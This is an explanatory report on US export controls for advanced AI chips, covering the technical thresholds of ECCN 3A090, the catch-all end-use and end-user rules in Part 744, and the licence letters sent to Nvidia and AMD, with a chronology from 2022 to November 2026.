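# Export controls on advanced AI chips, end-user lists and catch-all rules: how they fit together and what they have achieved

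## How export controls work and why chips face two kinds of rule

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get the government's permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main rules for items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Since October 2022 BIS has used the EAR to restrict sales of advanced artificial intelligence chips, especially to China. Companies use these chips, most of them from the American company Nvidia, to train and run large AI models.

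Advanced chips are subject to two kinds of export rule at once. List-based controls depend on the item's technical characteristics, so a chip above a certain speed needs a licence for export to China, whoever buys it. Catch-all controls depend on the buyer or the use, and can cover items that no technical list mentions, even a cooling fan.

### Exports, licences and the control list

In the simplest case, an export is a shipment out of the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which covers the scope of the EAR, also defines two kinds of transactions that happen entirely abroad. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as from Singapore to China. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. A Malaysian data centre makes an in-country transfer if it sells its servers to another firm in Malaysia, and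 may also make one if it keeps the servers but puts them to a new use.

The definitions are this broad because US jurisdiction follows the item. The EAR cover everything inside the United States, US-origin goods anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made goods that contain US parts or depend on US technology. A US-origin item stays under the rules "regardless of how many times it is reexported, transferred, or sold", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports* (2015).

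Most items under US jurisdiction can be exported without a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. BIS often announces in advance how it will treat licence applications. A "presumption of denial" means applicants should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. Licence exceptions are standing permissions that an exporter can use without applying, provided the transaction meets their conditions.

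The technical entries are in the Commerce Control List. Joyner's 2004 law journal article, *The Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative*, put the list at about 2,400 items. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips are in 3A090, and computers that contain them are in 4A090. An entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security, and the exporter normally checks those reasons against the destination in a table called the Country Chart. An X where a reason and the destination meet means the sale needs a licence.

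Items under US jurisdiction that match no entry fall into a residual class called EAR99. In the speech *"Catch All" Controls*, the Commerce Department analyst Brian Nilsson (2000) said that such items made up over 95 percent of US exports. An EAR99 item usually needs no licence, but one can be required depending on who is buying the item or how it will be used.

### The exporter's questions, and one invented sale

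The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732*, a guide for exporters within the EAR, sets out five questions. The first four are what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The fifth is worded unclearly as "What else do they do?" and concerns whether a US person's help with a deal, such as financing or freight forwarding, itself needs a licence.

The control list and the Country Chart normally work together to restrict exports by item and destination. Prohibitions based on recipient and use apply to everything subject to the EAR unless a rule provides otherwise, so an exporter who has correctly classified a product as EAR99 still has to check who will receive it and how it will be used.

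A hypothetical distributor in Ohio sells fifty steel server racks to a bank in São Paulo. The distributor needs no licence because the racks are EAR99, the bank is on no end-user list, and the racks are for its payroll computers.

Now suppose the bank orders servers full of Nvidia's best chips instead. The change of item alone means the sale needs a licence, as such sales to Brazil have since 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that BIS added Brazil and four other countries to the chip controls because of the risk of diversion, meaning onward movement to an undeclared user or destination.

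The same steel racks would generally need a licence if they were sent to Tehran, because Iran is under a US embargo. If they stayed in São Paulo but were sold to a company on the Entity List, BIS's main list of foreign parties of concern, they would usually need one too, because in most cases a listing covers every item subject to the EAR. And if a buyer on no list mentioned, even informally, that the racks were for a chemical weapons laboratory, the distributor would need a licence because it would know the end use.

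If a German firm instead makes the racks and ships them from Hamburg to the same laboratory, and the distributor in Ohio only arranges the freight, the racks may not be subject to the EAR. The distributor still needs a licence, because a US person's freight forwarding counts as support for a weapons programme.

Licence exceptions can rescue some sales that trip the control list. They rarely help when the problem is the recipient or the use.

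### Where the catch-all rules came from

The first American catch-all controls, introduced in the early 1980s, covered items for nuclear uses. According to Nilsson, officials had realised in the 1970s that the US control system, though one of the broadest in the world, could not stop people from building weapons of mass destruction with ordinary goods.

The end of the Cold War brought major cuts to the lists, which largely explain why the Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 but fewer than 13,000 in 1999. Over the same years, Iraq was using low-level dual-use goods to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles, which the United States discovered around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative (EPCI) of the early 1990s was meant to address this problem while keeping the lists short. It required exporters to apply for a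 licence for any item, listed or not, if they knew it was going into a weapons programme.

Investigations into breaches of its export laws in the 1980s led Germany to adopt a catch-all clause at about the same time, in 1990, as Joyner recounts. The European Community's regulation on dual-use goods later absorbed its provisions on weapons of mass destruction and missiles, but Germany kept its own clause on conventional arms, which applied to thirteen countries. The multilateral control regimes, groups of supplier states such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group that agree on common lists, adopted catch-all provisions in the early 2000s.

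Under EPCI, exporters could become liable if they knew about a weapons use or if the government informed them of one. The definition of knowledge that Joyner quotes includes "an awareness of a high probability", and regulators can infer that awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts, so declining to ask does not protect a seller. BIS publishes examples of "red flags", circumstances that should make a seller suspicious. Nilsson's example was an order for a high-performance computer from a small bakery.

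However, an exporter has no duty to verify what the customer says unless there is a red flag or the rules specifically require it.

### Why a list of names counts as catch-all

The "inform" route grew out of exporters' complaints that they did not know which buyers worried the government. Officials responded by writing to individual companies and publishing names in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules. Once a name was published, in Nilsson's words, "exporters are considered to be informed".

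End-user lists belong to the catch-all framework in the sense that a published name gives every exporter knowledge that each would otherwise have had to gather alone. The law also groups end-use and end-user rules together in Part 744 of the EAR. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, authorises a list of "foreign persons and end uses" in a single provision, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites.

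In daily use, however, a list of names feels much more like a technical list, because a compliance clerk looks up a company and gets a yes or a no. It also has the same weakness, since a newly registered company will not be on it.

The term "catch-all" is used loosely. In its guidance on customers, the Bureau of Industry and Security applies it to the nonproliferation rules that depend on knowledge, which are only some of the rules in Part 744. The compliance page of RPI, an American university, applies it to EAR99. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774—Commerce Control List Order of Review*, a copy of the official instructions for classifying items, uses it for paragraphs in the separate US munitions list that cover items not listed individually. For chips, the most useful distinction is Nilsson's, between controls on the capabilities of equipment and controls on its end use or end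 user. The Entity List is an end-user control.

### What each kind does well, and badly

A major advantage of a technical list is that people can check products against it. A chip's speed is on its data sheet, so the exporter can classify it without help. BIS must also provide the classification on request. Joyner found the process slow and complex but "fairly systematic and predictable".

A fixed performance threshold covers more chips as the technology improves. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured two decades of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that dominates AI. Their speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI work, doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, speed increases roughly sevenfold in four years, so a threshold that caught only the very best chips in 2022 would catch fairly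 ordinary ones by 2026 unless BIS kept revising it.

The effect of the controls also depends on where BIS sets the performance threshold. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate a 23.6-fold performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips, which recent policy changes could cut to 3.54-fold. Because the threshold is published, companies can design chips that fall just below it. BIS revised its chip rules in October 2023, a year after issuing the first ones, and described the revision as closing loopholes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

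Catch-all rules avoid this problem because nobody has to predict which item will matter. They also make the people closest to the deal responsible for the first check, which Joyner considered an advantage for a government with few inspectors.

But the check depends on what the seller knows, and the law is vague about how much a seller ought to find out, including whether a small firm owes the same diligence as a multinational. Joyner argued in 2004 that the definition of knowledge covered four states of mind, from purpose to negligence, that the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, keeps separate, so the rules risked being unconstitutionally vague. Little case law existed to settle the point, because the government had brought only a handful of EPCI charges in a decade and almost all such cases ended in settlements. Joyner therefore thought the rules' effectiveness "largely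 a matter for speculation". Although the targets then were weapons programmes, this is still a reason not to treat the existence of a catch-all rule as evidence that it works.

Vague rules are a problem for honest exporters, but front companies whose paperwork looks in order are a bigger problem for the government. A seller who sees no red flag may lawfully rely on what such a company says.

### Why AI chips strain both

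Unlike a rocket nozzle, a GPU gives almost no hint of its purpose. GPUs began as hardware for graphics and games, and by June 2025 all five of the world's fastest supercomputers used them, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note. They suit AI because its core operations are multiplications of matrices and vectors, which a GPU does in parallel at enormous scale. The same chip can be used to recommend shoes for an online shop, model proteins in a university laboratory or sort satellite images for an army.

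So a technical list cannot restrict military buyers without also restricting civilian ones. The United States has accepted this in China's case. Its list-based rule covers the whole country, and a games studio needs a licence for an advanced chip just as a missile institute does.

Catch-all rules are also hard to apply to chips, because the seller can see who is buying but not what the chip will compute next year, and an owner can change the use by loading different software. The law may treat that change as an in-country transfer, but nothing moves that a customs officer could inspect. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the chip controls depend on being able to verify end use and end user after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and block access through cloud services. The controls themselves provided none of these abilities when Ansari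 wrote in April.

BIS has since acted on cloud services with a rule that combines the two approaches. It covers only chips and computers in the advanced entries of the control list, and it applies when the exporter knows that a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule gives the government a legal basis for restricting rented computing, but it does not help the seller find out who the data centre's customers are.

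US officials have justified the controls mainly on security grounds. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it aimed to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage", according to a summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide chip licensing, was meant to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while giving cooperative buyers access, according to the same firm's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The newest rule is meant to prevent circumvention of existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

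The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a broader aim in the whole sequence. In its reading, the United States wants to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power behind the most capable AI models, for both "military and civilian purposes". A slowdown in China's commercial AI would then be part of what the controls are meant to achieve, whereas it would be largely a side effect if the aim were military. Any verdict on the controls therefore depends partly on which reading is used.

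### Chronology, October 2022 to November 2026

- **7 October 2022:** BIS releases its first controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking.
- **17 November 2023:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) takes effect. The headquarters rule begins: advanced chips need a licence for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country (Country Group D:5, which includes China) or Macau, wherever the company receives them.
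- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **30 September 2025:** BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule, which extends list restrictions to companies in which listed parties hold at least 50 percent.
- **10 November 2025:** A one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule begins, according to the Federal Register (2025).
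- **15 January 2026:** BIS publishes its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau.
- **31 May 2026:** BIS guidance confirms that the headquarters rule remains in force, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.
- **9 November 2026:** The Bureau of Industry and Security extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027.
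- **19 November 2026:** The rule on remote access takes effect and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster reports.

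## Which chips are restricted by their technical performance

ECCN 3A090, the control-list entry for advanced AI chips, covers processors based on their total speed and their speed per square millimetre of silicon. It applies to any kind of processor that is fast enough, including GPUs, tensor processing units and custom-built accelerators. Computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain such a chip fall under ECCN 4A090.

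Some servers belong in other entries, for instance because they encrypt data. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added ".z" paragraphs to nine of those entries, which show exporters where the chip restrictions also apply. These paragraphs replaced a vaguer phrase about any other item of similar performance.

### How the rule measures a chip

The measure of speed is total processing performance (TPP):

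TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip could theoretically perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Data sheets usually count this as two operations, which is why the formula contains a 2. An exporter can therefore multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length, which is the size in bits of the numbers being multiplied.

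Multiplying operations per second by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. In an example from the February 2025 correction to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. If a chip handles several formats, the highest result counts. Speeds that rely on skipping zeros, known as sparsity, do not count.

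Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. (Nvidia's advertised figure with sparsity is twice as high.)

The second measurement is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The H100's measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 19.4. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type in modern chips, count towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package.

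The cut-offs are as follows.

| Paragraph | Chips it covers |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The summary of BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists no changes to these numbers.

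Paragraph .b is the milder of the two because data-centre chips it covers can qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, under which the exporter notifies BIS of the sale instead of applying for a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both paragraphs if their TPP is below 4,800. If their TPP is 4,800 or more, they can also qualify for the exception, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg expected to affect a small number of high-end gaming chips.

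### From the A800 to the H20

The first version of 3A090, in October 2022, used a different pair of conditions. It restricted only chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and whose connections to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second in total. Connection speed matters because training a large model can take thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results.

But a chip that failed either condition could still be exported to China. Nvidia created the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically identical to the restricted A100 and H100 apart from slower links and, on the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic. Both had links of 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 on the A100 and 900 on the H100. The weaker 64-bit arithmetic matters far more for scientific simulation than for AI, and the H800 kept the H100's full TPP for AI work.

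BIS tightened the controls in October 2023 because it had learned of additional chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as it wrote in a January 2025 account. The new rule dropped the condition on link speed, which brought the A800 and H800 under control, and added a threshold for performance density.

The density threshold addresses another way around the rule, which is to split a large chip into smaller ones. If a designer cut an H100 into four equal chips and sold them separately, each would have a TPP of about 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold. Each would also have a quarter of the silicon, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would fall under 3A090.a. To get below the density threshold, the designer would have to accept less speed from the same area of expensive silicon.

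Nvidia did that with the H20. It performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 points below the 2,400 line. Its die is the same size as the H100's, but much of the processing capacity is disabled, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have put a chip of its speed in 3A090.b, the notification tier. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 in China without a notification or a licence until April 2025, when BIS told the company by letter that it needed a licence.

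A chip with a TPP of 2,400 avoids 3A090.b only if its performance density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Chipmakers can normally print a single die of up to about 850 square millimetres, so a slightly faster chip was not a realistic option.

Because the 2023 rule no longer took link speed into account, the H20 could also have the 900-gigabyte-per-second connections that the H800 lacked. The table gives approximate figures for the main server versions of these chips. The TPP of the B300, Nvidia's fastest chip of 2025, is derived from the performance gaps that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated.

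| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Paragraph today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | None |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | 3A090.a |
| B300 | 56,000 | Over 30 | 1,800 | 8,000 | 3A090.a |

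### Why memory matters, and what the rule does about it

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but faster memory. For some work the memory counts for more.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, and uses all of them for every token, the chip reads 70 gigabytes per token. This takes the H20 about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 21. The arithmetic for each token, roughly 140 billion operations, takes even the H20 less than half a millisecond. So with a single user, the H20 produces text faster than the H100, even though the H20's processor is idle most of the time.

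The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it then uses each parameter it reads from memory for many calculations. Training and processing long prompts also reuse data heavily, so the H100's greater computing power makes it much faster at both. TPP is a reasonable guide to a chip's value for training but a poor one for running finished models, at least when the chip handles few requests at a time.

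In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed next to the processor. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the rule added eight entries to the control list and revised eight more, covering chipmaking equipment, software and HBM. A new paragraph, 3A090.c, restricts HBM with more than two gigabytes a second of bandwidth for each square millimetre of its package. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this generally permits the older HBM2 standard and restricts HBM2e and everything after it.

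However, the paragraph does not apply to HBM that shares a package with a processor, if processing is the package's main function. A Chinese company could no longer buy the memory stacks separately without a licence, but it could still buy an H20 with the same kind of stacks inside. The rule therefore made it harder for Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei to get the HBM they need for their own products, but did not affect buyers of Nvidia's chips.

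In January 2026, BIS added memory bandwidth to the test for complete chips, but only for deciding how to treat licence applications. It offered case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets these limits, but the B300 does not.

### What the thresholds miss

A performance threshold is easy to apply when the seller designed the chip and publishes a data sheet, but harder to apply at a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. BIS acknowledged in January 2025 that customers may misstate a chip's performance, that contracts can stop a foundry from analysing the design file, and that even with the file a foundry may not be able to tell whether the chip exceeds the threshold. A customer can also have the finished silicon packaged elsewhere into a product that exceeds it.

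BIS therefore gave foundries and packaging companies a substitute test. They must presume that a logic chip made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or better is a restricted data-centre chip, unless an approved source vouches for it or its transistor count is low enough, with a basic limit of 30 billion. Process technology and transistor count are much easier to verify than TPP, but they have little to do with AI, so the test can also disrupt a good deal of ordinary trade. In November 2026 BIS made the presumption harder to overcome for designers in certain countries. Within days, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had reportedly stopped some deliveries, and the affected products could include chips for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

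A per-chip limit also doesn't account for how many chips the customer has. Seven H20s have slightly more TPP than one H100, though they use more space and electricity, and splitting work between them loses some of that performance. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's new control on remote access applies when the chips in one data centre, or in several linked ones, have a combined TPP above 12,000,000. That is equivalent to about 758 H100s or 214 B300s.

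TPP also doesn't account for software. It measures a chip's theoretical peak performance, but the performance a developer gets depends heavily on how well the code keeps the chip busy. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that it relied on a few thousand H800s and compensated for their slow links by reorganising how the chips divided and passed on their work. Link speed was the only feature Nvidia had degraded to satisfy the 2022 rule.

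### How a fixed line ages

The TPP threshold of 4,800 has not changed since October 2022. It was about 30 percent of the H100's TPP then, and less than 9 percent of the B300's by 2025.

Del Sozzo and colleagues checked 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, released from the mid-2000s to 2025, against the 2022 rule and the 2025 version, which kept the October 2023 limits on processors. For each year, they compared the highest TPP on the market with the highest that Nvidia could export. No GPU from before 2019 exceeded either set of limits, while most from 2020 onwards exceeded at least one.

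The study's 23.6-fold gap is between the B300 and the H20, the best unrestricted chip under the 2025 version of the rule. Under the 2022 rule, the gap would have been 3.54-fold. The gap also falls to 3.54-fold when the study counts the H200 as exportable, following the US decision in December 2025 to allow sales to approved customers. The two figures match because the H800, which passed the 2022 test, has the same processing speed as the H200.

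The gap in value for money is smaller. The B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200.

These figures compare single chips at their theoretical peak performance. They assume that the controls work and that no company outside the controls' reach sells a comparable chip. The lower figure also counts the H200 as available, although it still needs a licence. The B300's TPP is based on 4-bit arithmetic, its fastest format, which suits running models better than training them. At 8 bits, the B300 has at most about two and a half times the H200's performance.

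Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and bandwidth of GPU memory double every 3.3 to 3.4 years, growing less than half as fast as 16-bit computing speed. So a chip designed to stay under a TPP limit quickly falls behind newer chips in computing speed but remains fairly competitive in memory. The B300, for example, has 23.6 times the H20's TPP but only twice its memory bandwidth.

Fixed limits make sense if BIS aims to keep Chinese buyers below a certain absolute capability, but maintaining a constant US lead would require raising them regularly. Fixed limits could also come to restrict ordinary goods, because gaming hardware keeps getting faster and the exemption for chips outside data centres ends at a TPP of 4,800. BIS has allowed for such progress in its foundry rules, which raise the transistor limit for chips without HBM to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, but it has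 not scheduled increases in the TPP limits.

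## Rules that depend on what the chip will be used for

The catch-all rules in Part 744 of the EAR can require a licence even for a chip below every limit in ECCN 3A090. Some cover everything under US jurisdiction, including EAR99 goods, while others cover only certain entries on the control list.

Gaming chips generally fall under both types of catch-all rule, because most of them are not EAR99. A graphics chip too slow for 3A090 usually belongs in ECCN 3A991, a low-level entry for electronic devices, or in 5A992 if its encryption features decide the classification. In October 2022 BIS added a paragraph to 3A991 for processors that perform at least 8 trillion operations a second, which current gaming cards exceed many times over. Exporters can normally ship 3A991 items to China without a licence, but the narrower catch-all rules list 3A991 by number.

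The table summarises the rules that matter most for chips. It is based on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024), which contains the full text of Part 744, and on later versions of individual sections.

| Rule | End use or end user | Items | Countries | Licensing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| § 744.2 | Nuclear explosives and certain reactor and fuel activities | Any, including EAR99 | All except 22, mostly US allies | Review against nine factors, such as the buyer's record |
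| § 744.3 | Rockets and drones with a range of 300 km or more, or of any range if they deliver weapons of mass destruction | Any, including EAR99 | Country Group D:4, which includes China; almost worldwide for delivery of such weapons | Denial if the item would make a material contribution |
| § 744.4 | Chemical and biological weapons | Any, including EAR99 | Worldwide | Denial if the item would make a material contribution |
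| § 744.6 | A US person's support for the weapons uses above, military intelligence or advanced chipmaking | Includes items outside the EAR | Varies with the use | Denial for material contributions to weapons; mostly a presumption of denial for the rest |
| § 744.21 | Military end uses and users | Listed items, including 3A991, for China and four other countries; any item for Russia and Belarus | Those seven countries | Presumption of denial; stricter for Russia and Belarus |
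| § 744.22 | Military intelligence | Any, including EAR99 | China, Russia and other named countries, plus embargoed ones such as Iran | Presumption of denial |
| § 744.23 | Supercomputers | Chips and computers in certain entries, including 3A991 | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Usually a presumption of denial |
| § 744.23 | Factories that make advanced chips | Any, including EAR99 | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Usually a presumption of denial |

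### Weapons programmes and help from US persons

Under the chemical and biological weapons rule, a single graphics card, or even the fan that cools it, needs a licence if the seller knows that someone will use it to design such a weapon, anywhere in the world. The nuclear rule covers indirect uses too, so it could apply to a chip in a computer that simulates warheads.

Under the missile rule, sellers need a licence if they know that an item will go into a rocket or drone programme in a D:4 country but cannot determine the range of the rocket or drone. This is unusual, because licence requirements elsewhere in Part 744 usually don't apply to sellers who lack the relevant knowledge.

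The hypothetical Ohio distributor's freight forwarding fell under § 744.6, which restricts support by US persons. Under the text in force in August 2026 (eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*), support also includes financing, servicing and negotiation. The rule can apply to an American working abroad, for example for a reseller in Dubai.

Congress extended this approach to foreign military intelligence in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS implemented it in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). The list does not include support for an ordinary army unit, although other US laws may restrict it.

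Since October 2022, BIS has also used § 744.6 to require licences when US persons deliver or service equipment for advanced Chinese chip factories. This requirement exempts clerical work. It also exempts Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer.

### Soldiers, contractors and intelligence agencies

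The rule on military buyers is less strict for China than for Russia. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, a seller needs a licence to send anything to a Russian army unit. For a Chinese unit, the seller needs one only for items listed in a supplement to Part 744, which has about fifty entries. The supplement includes 5A992 and all of 3A991, but not EAR99 goods. So if no other rule applies, an American firm can sell cooling fans to a Chinese army base without a licence, but not gaming graphics cards.

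"Military end user" includes the armed services, the national police and most government intelligence organisations. It also includes any person or company whose activities are intended to support a military end use, such as developing, producing, maintaining or operating military equipment. A private drone-maker can therefore qualify without appearing on a list.

However, this applies only inside the buyer's home country. An unlisted Chinese military supplier with an office in Kuala Lumpur does not count as a military end user there, because BIS limits the category outside China to the names on its Military End-User List. The seller still needs a licence if it knows the office will send the chips to China for military use.

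The rule on military intelligence also covers EAR99 items. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* gives the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department as China's example, but the rule also covers intelligence units in China's armed forces that it does not name. China's civilian intelligence agencies fall under the milder military rule, so the cooling fans would need a licence to go to the Joint Staff Department's bureau but not to a civilian intelligence agency.

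### Supercomputers and chip factories

The EAR define a supercomputer, whatever its purpose, as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.

Nvidia's H20 can perform about 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so roughly 4,550 of them reach the 200-petaflop limit. They would fill about 570 eight-chip servers, and the servers themselves would take up less than a tenth of the permitted space. In TPP, this cluster equals about 680 H100s, which a large AI company would consider small. The definition originated in scientific computing, but an ordinary commercial AI data centre can easily meet it.

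The Bureau of Industry and Security's current rule, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, covers chips, computers and certain related assemblies and components for building, running, repairing or upgrading a supercomputer in China. Other items, such as plain steel racks, are exempt.

For factories that make advanced chips, the same section covers any item under US jurisdiction, so racks sold to them do need a licence. As with missiles, a seller can need a licence even when it is unsure of the end use. If it knows that a Chinese factory makes chips but not whether they are advanced, it still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology.

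BIS also introduced the headquarters rule in § 744.23, according to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Unlike the rest of the section, that rule applies to chips that meet the technical thresholds.

Under § 744.23, BIS normally presumes denial for Chinese companies, but it reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made product can do the same job and needs no licence under that section. BIS presumes approval for companies from the United States and certain allied countries unless Chinese owners hold a majority.

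### What the seller has to know

Most of these rules depend on what the seller knows at the time of export. Being aware that a chip will very probably end up in a missile laboratory counts as knowledge. For military buyers, the prohibited use need only be part of the purpose, so a seller cannot defend a sale on the grounds that the customer will also use the chips for other work, such as payroll.

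BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to Part 732, lists typical red flags:

- The buyer won't say what the product is for.
- The product doesn't fit the buyer's business.
- The buyer offers cash for an expensive item that companies normally finance.
- The buyer turns down routine installation or training.
- The final destination is a freight forwarder.

A seller must inquire into any red flag. If the customer has a convincing explanation, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the seller must hold off or take the matter to BIS, for example by applying for a licence. BIS also warns sellers not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from volunteering awkward facts or telling sales staff to keep quiet about them.

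BIS expects US persons who deal with Chinese chip factories to do due diligence by checking public information, market data, the buyer's statements about end use and what the product can do. They can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion on a particular factory.

BIS added eight red flags for the chip trade in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. It published more in May 2025, in guidance on diversion. These included a customer that had never bought advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, and a data centre that could not confirm it had enough power and cooling to run the servers it had ordered.

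These signs help with large orders of servers, where the buyer needs a building, a power supply and a plausible business. They are less useful for a few boxes of gaming cards.

### How BIS stopped sales by letter

BIS can also require a licence regardless of what the seller knows. In an "is informed" letter, it tells a company that a particular export needs a licence because the risk of a prohibited use is unacceptable. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give this notice. If the notice is oral, a written version must follow within two working days. Under most of the rules in Part 744, a company that receives notice while goods are in transit must stop the shipment until it gets a licence.

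These letters are not normally public. The two best-known cases came to light because they affected companies with shareholders to inform.

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. According to Nvidia's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 31 August, the requirement took effect immediately, and the government's stated reason was the risk of a military end use or end user. The requirement also covered future Nvidia chips that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia estimated that about $400 million in potential sales was at risk that quarter.

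AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, told Reuters that it had also received new requirements. They covered its MI250 chip, but AMD believed the older MI100 was unaffected.

No entry for advanced AI chips existed at that point. BIS published one, 3A090, six weeks later, in October 2022, and it initially used the same two measures as the letter to Nvidia. The letters had in effect applied the new technical control to the two companies that mattered most before other exporters or Chinese buyers could read it.

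The H20 letter came in April 2025, two and a half years after the list-based rule. Nvidia reported in a filing that month that the government had told it of the licence requirement on 9 April and had said on 14 April that it would last indefinitely. The government cited the risk that the chips would be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China. The requirement covered the H20 and any other Nvidia chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. These features had made the H20 attractive, and 3A090 did not then limit either of them in processors.

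Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and later booked $4.5 billion. AMD said the new requirement applied to its MI308 chip and estimated charges of up to $800 million.

In both letters, BIS used its power over end use to create what was really a technical control rather than a catch-all control in the usual sense. Nvidia's description of the H20 requirement includes no test of what a customer was doing. The requirement covered China and the other D:5 countries, along with companies based there.

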